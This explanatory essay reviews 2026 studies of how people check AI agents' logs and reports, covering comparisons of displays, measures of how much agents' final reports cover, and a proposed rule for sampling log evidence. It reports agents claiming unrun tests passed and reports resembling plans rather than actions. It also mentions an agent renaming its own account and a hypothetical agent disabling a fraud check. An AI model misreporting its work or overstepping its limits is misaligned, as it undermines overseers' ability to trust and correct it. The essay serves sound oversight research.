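The software that runs an agent records each action, such as a command or a click, with its result and sometimes a screenshot. The agent itself writes the plan, running commentary and final report. Because an agent can describe something it never did, its commentary is weaker evidence than the recorded actions, though the same log often contains both.

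In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 records of agents using the web. The agents took about 12 steps per task, but only about three mattered for checking the answer. Shortening the records therefore makes sense, but each way of doing it loses some information.

| What evaluators see | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The agent's final report | Most of the actions, and often whether they worked |
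| A written summary of each stage | Slips in carrying out the stage, such as a filter the agent never applied |
| Links to the pages the agent visited | The search terms, filters and sort order it used there |
| Screenshots | Anything off the screen or between two captures |
| A flowchart of the steps | Whether the agent carried out each step correctly |
| A checklist of requirements | The order of events, and anything not on the list |

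A link may not preserve the settings an agent used on a page. For example, if the agent sorted flats by price and filtered them for students, the link may open the page without either setting. The evaluator then has to redo the search to see what the agent saw.

### An order with a missing item

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check records of an AI agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser. Its usual display lists every step with a written explanation, summarizes each stage, and shows screenshots alongside.

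In the first study, one participant ordered a Hawaiian pizza, garlic puffs and fries. According to the agent's written log, it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser contained only two. An overseer who treated the participant's approval as a judgment of the real cart would conclude that the participant didn't mind the missing item.

Participants gave the agent three preset tasks at once and could correct it as it worked. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

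| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Add a pizza to a cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to a file | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

Participants working with the agent got 16 of 31 attempts wrong. In the aquarium task, the agent's most common error was estimating a youth price it couldn't find, which happened to six participants. Three of them noticed, but none of those three got the right answer.

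Some verdicts did show what people wanted. One participant noticed that the agent had saved only five of six recipes and considered that good enough.

### Flowchart, citations or specification

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand. The flowchart showed the main steps in order. The citation display was a short text justifying the answer, with phrases linked to screenshots. The specification listed the answer's requirements, with a tick beside each one met, followed by the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests. The full record remained available with all three.

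Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged finished tasks. Each display came with two wrong answers and one right one.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

The specification did best, but people took longest with it and went back to the full record eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Several people found the specification hard to follow because it separated the facts from the order in which things happened. The comparison is weak because each display was tested on different tasks, and the flowchart's tasks may have contained the two hardest errors.

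Participants' comments on their mistakes are more informative than the scores. Half of the participants accepted a wrong answer at least once because the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable", and added that they might have done the same.

A sensible process is poor evidence that a run succeeded, because failed runs often have one too. "Open the aquarium's site, find the prices, multiply by four visits, subtract" describes both a run that found the youth price and one that guessed it. Suppose 95% of successful runs and 80% of failed ones follow a sensible process, and half of all runs succeed. An evaluator who sees a sensible process should then raise their estimate of the chance of success only from 50% to 54%. A flowchart of the agent's steps therefore leaves out most of what distinguishes good runs from bad ones.

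The researchers filled in the specification's ticks from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. A checklist made this way for the pizza order would have had ticks next to all three items.

People's preferences were also an unreliable guide to which evidence to show. On average, participants liked the specification best and the full record least, but they ranked the full record first for checking an answer.

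### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

The third study tested a new interface that built on the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant text and screenshots in the full record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the usual display. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Usual display | New interface |
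|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report overall accuracy of 73% with the usual display and 77% with the other. The paper's remaining averages imply that people caught the same number of wrong answers with either display, which makes the result less encouraging. The difference in accuracy comes entirely from two right answers that people rejected when using the usual display.

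The new interface made people more confident in their judgments when they missed errors. The researchers suspect this was because of the green ticks, some of which were wrong. An overseer who gives more weight to confident judgments would therefore give more weight to these mistakes.

The samples are too small to estimate any of the differences precisely. The 95% interval for the time saved when catching an error includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence after a missed error barely excludes it. The difference in the share of errors caught is uncertain by about 28 percentage points either way, even if we treat every judgment as independent, so the interface could lead people to catch many more errors or many fewer. Researchers would need about 375 judgments of wrong answers per interface to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 54% to 64%. At two per person,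 that is nearly 190 participants.

Twelve people are enough to discover what can go wrong, since a problem that affects one evaluator in five has a 93% chance of turning up at least once. The pizza order and the remarks about sensible processes are findings of this kind, and they are useful even without percentages. But the participants all worked for one firm and had used agents before, so other evaluators may have different problems.

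### Finding facts in a record and judging the result

Other 2026 studies reported larger gains in accuracy, mostly on easier questions. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) showed a coding agent's run as a tree of steps, with failures in red. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) separated an agent's reasoning, actions and files into different views. HANSEL, a system by Zhang and colleagues, picks out the web pages an agent relied on, reopens them with the agent's filters and searches in place, and highlights the relevant parts.

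| Study | People | What they had to do | Correct (usual → new display) | Average time (usual → new display) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 20 | Answer questions about what happened in a run | 76% → 95% | 100 s → 44 s |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | Look up facts in a run | 80% → 93% | 145 s → 90 s |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 | Check an answer and correct it if necessary | 75% → 82% | 168 s → 130 s |
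| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 | Decide whether an answer is right | 73% → 77% | 233 s → 221 s |

The times for Zhang and colleagues cover only the tasks that people got right.

In the first two studies, the researchers wrote questions whose answers were in the record, and Zhao and colleagues told participants where to look. In the other two, people had to decide whether the agent had done the job, which can depend on something the agent never looked at. The gains in accuracy in those two studies were small, and neither study established that they were real. With HANSEL, people gave the correct answer in 19 of the 28 cases where the agent was wrong, compared with 17 of 28 with the usual display. A clearer record seems to help people find what it contains, but the evidence that it helps them reach the right verdict is much weaker.

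Evaluators also have to read the red marks in Yan and colleagues' display with care. In one of their examples, a run had three failures. The first was harmless because the agent's later searches worked. The other two occurred because the agent had no tool for writing files, and they prevented it from producing the web page the user had asked for. A mistake that triggers no error, such as a guessed price, would not turn red.

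With the usual display, almost a quarter of the successful checks began with the participant opening a browser and redoing the task. With HANSEL, none did, and nearly all began with the selected pages. Starting from those pages saves time, but an independent search can find a cheaper flat that isn't on any page the agent visited. HANSEL also left out about 14% of the pages that the researchers considered relevant.

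Two smaller results show why study design matters. In *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), five people got 21 of 25 answers right with a new viewer, but they always used it after the old one, so practice may have helped. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 16 developers either a chat window or the same chat with a live map of the software project. Both groups finished every task and understood the project about equally well. The developers with the map trusted the agent less and found the work more mentally demanding, but these findings don't show whether they would have caught more errors.

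### How people supervise coding agents

In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), 17 developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews. Their oversight began before the agent did any work, when they configured it and went over its plan. Showing evaluators only the finished work leaves out this earlier stage, when people often say what they want.

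Delegating work can also leave people less able to judge it. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 computer science students built a website using either a coding agent or a chatbot that left them to write or adapt the code. According to the summary in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), students with the agent did better at first but understood their code less. They lost most of their advantage when they had to extend the website without the agent.

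The case study is about someone with no formal training in software engineering who used an agent to build a healthcare platform. She could not realistically have reviewed all the code, so linking an evaluator like her to it would achieve little. An overseer would have to turn the code into something she could check, such as a test in which she tries to book an appointment.

The best comparison doesn't show that agents make people careless. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive among the 669 developers whom Awan studied in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (2026), but the same happened among 228 developers in projects without agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends. The only large effect Awan associated with agents was that descriptions of proposed code changes became 77% longer. If agents wrote some of that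 text, reviewers had more of the agents' account to read but not necessarily more evidence.

### What agents leave out of their reports

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of an agent's work its final report covers. A typical report made four claims, and on average the claims referred to only 9.4% of the agent's actions. Reports have to omit some actions, since a complete report would be as long as the log. But low coverage was not a warning sign that the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. In sessions where this happened, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions.

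They also tested whether reports resemble the agent's plan more than its actions. After sorting everything into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, they calculated:

Drift = C(report, plan) − C(report, actions)

Here C is the share of the report's steps that also appear, in the same order, in the plan or in the actions. Suppose an agent plans to read some code, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the code but doesn't run the tests, then reports doing all three. C is 1 for the plan and 2/3 for the actions, so the drift is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

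The median drift was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the work (a rank correlation of 0.55). An evaluator who checks the report against the plan may therefore find that they agree closely in the very cases where the agent did something else. The measure is coarse because it uses only six types of action, and it can't show whether a particular claim is false.

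Researchers compared 99 claims by AI agents with the logs of the agents' work by hand and found no supporting action for 63 of them. In one session, the agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched through the test files and never run them. The researchers picked the 99 claims to cover a range of cases, so the result can't be used to estimate how often agents make unsupported claims. An AI model that checked the same claims accepted 37 of the 63 unsupported ones. An overseer who uses a model to match claims with evidence should expect it to accept too many.

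### A selection rule for one long record

Suppose an agent takes 400 actions to move a shop's website to new payment software. An overseer could select the evidence in three steps.

1. *Show the result and the requirements.* Before the run, the overseer writes down that customers must be able to pay by card, the website's tests must pass, and existing orders must stay the same. Afterwards, evaluators see a trial payment and a comparison of the orders before and after, taken from the website itself and not from the agent's report.
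2. *Link each claim to raw evidence.* If the agent reports that the tests passed, the link leads to the command that ran them and its full output. A claim without such evidence stays on display with a note that the overseer found none.
3. *Add random segments.* The overseer divides the log into 40 segments of ten actions and shows five, chosen by lot.

The first step catches failures visible at the end, like the missing item in the cart, but not harm that nobody thought to put on the list. For example, if the agent switched off a fraud check to get the payment through, all three requirements could still be met.

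The second step catches the tests that never ran. It can also reveal a guessed price, because no page would contain it. But it covers only what the agent reported, and genuine evidence can still be irrelevant. One agent in Zhang and colleagues' study searched for flats in Highland Park when the user wanted Detroit, so the price it found could be genuine but for the wrong place.

Random segments of the log can reveal things that are neither on the list nor in the report, and the agent can't predict which segments evaluators will see. Unlike a selection of surprising entries, they also give a fair picture of how often something happens, as long as evaluators know the segments are random. How likely they are to reveal a problem depends on how widely it is spread through the log.

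| Segments in which the problem is visible | Chance that five random segments include it | Segments needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 38 |
| 4 | 43% | 21 |
| 10 | 78% | 10 |

Five segments will probably reveal a habit of suppressing errors throughout the run, but they will usually miss a single deletion. They are better for learning about an agent than for checking that one run contains no such mistakes. If the agent makes one such mistake in every run, five segments from each of 20 runs have a 93% chance of including at least one. If evaluators recognise the mistake 54% of the time, the rate at which people caught wrong answers in the third study, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 75%.

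Randomly chosen segments of a log can miss the error that caused a failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs. The original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through a run, and its effect appeared much later. In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Random segments from this run would nearly always show the agent waiting and seldom show the renaming that explains the wait.

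The overseer can always show evaluators some types of rare but serious actions. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, 1,148 of the 355,942 actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a whole folder. That is about one action in 310, few enough for evaluators to see them all. But this works only for actions that the overseer knows how to search for, which might not include renaming an account.

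Evaluators would miss some errors even if they read all 400 actions. The log doesn't contain error messages that the agent discarded or better options that it never looked for. In 28% of Wang and colleagues' failed runs, nothing in the log contradicted the error before the run failed. To catch these errors, evaluators would probably have needed information from outside the log, such as the website's payment data or a customer's complaint.

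An overseer who wants to learn evaluators' values from these judgments also has to record which evidence each evaluator opened. Some participants in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues skipped screenshots that were one click away. If an evaluator approves the new payment system without opening the test results, the overseer should treat the approval as a response to the agent's claim that the tests passed.
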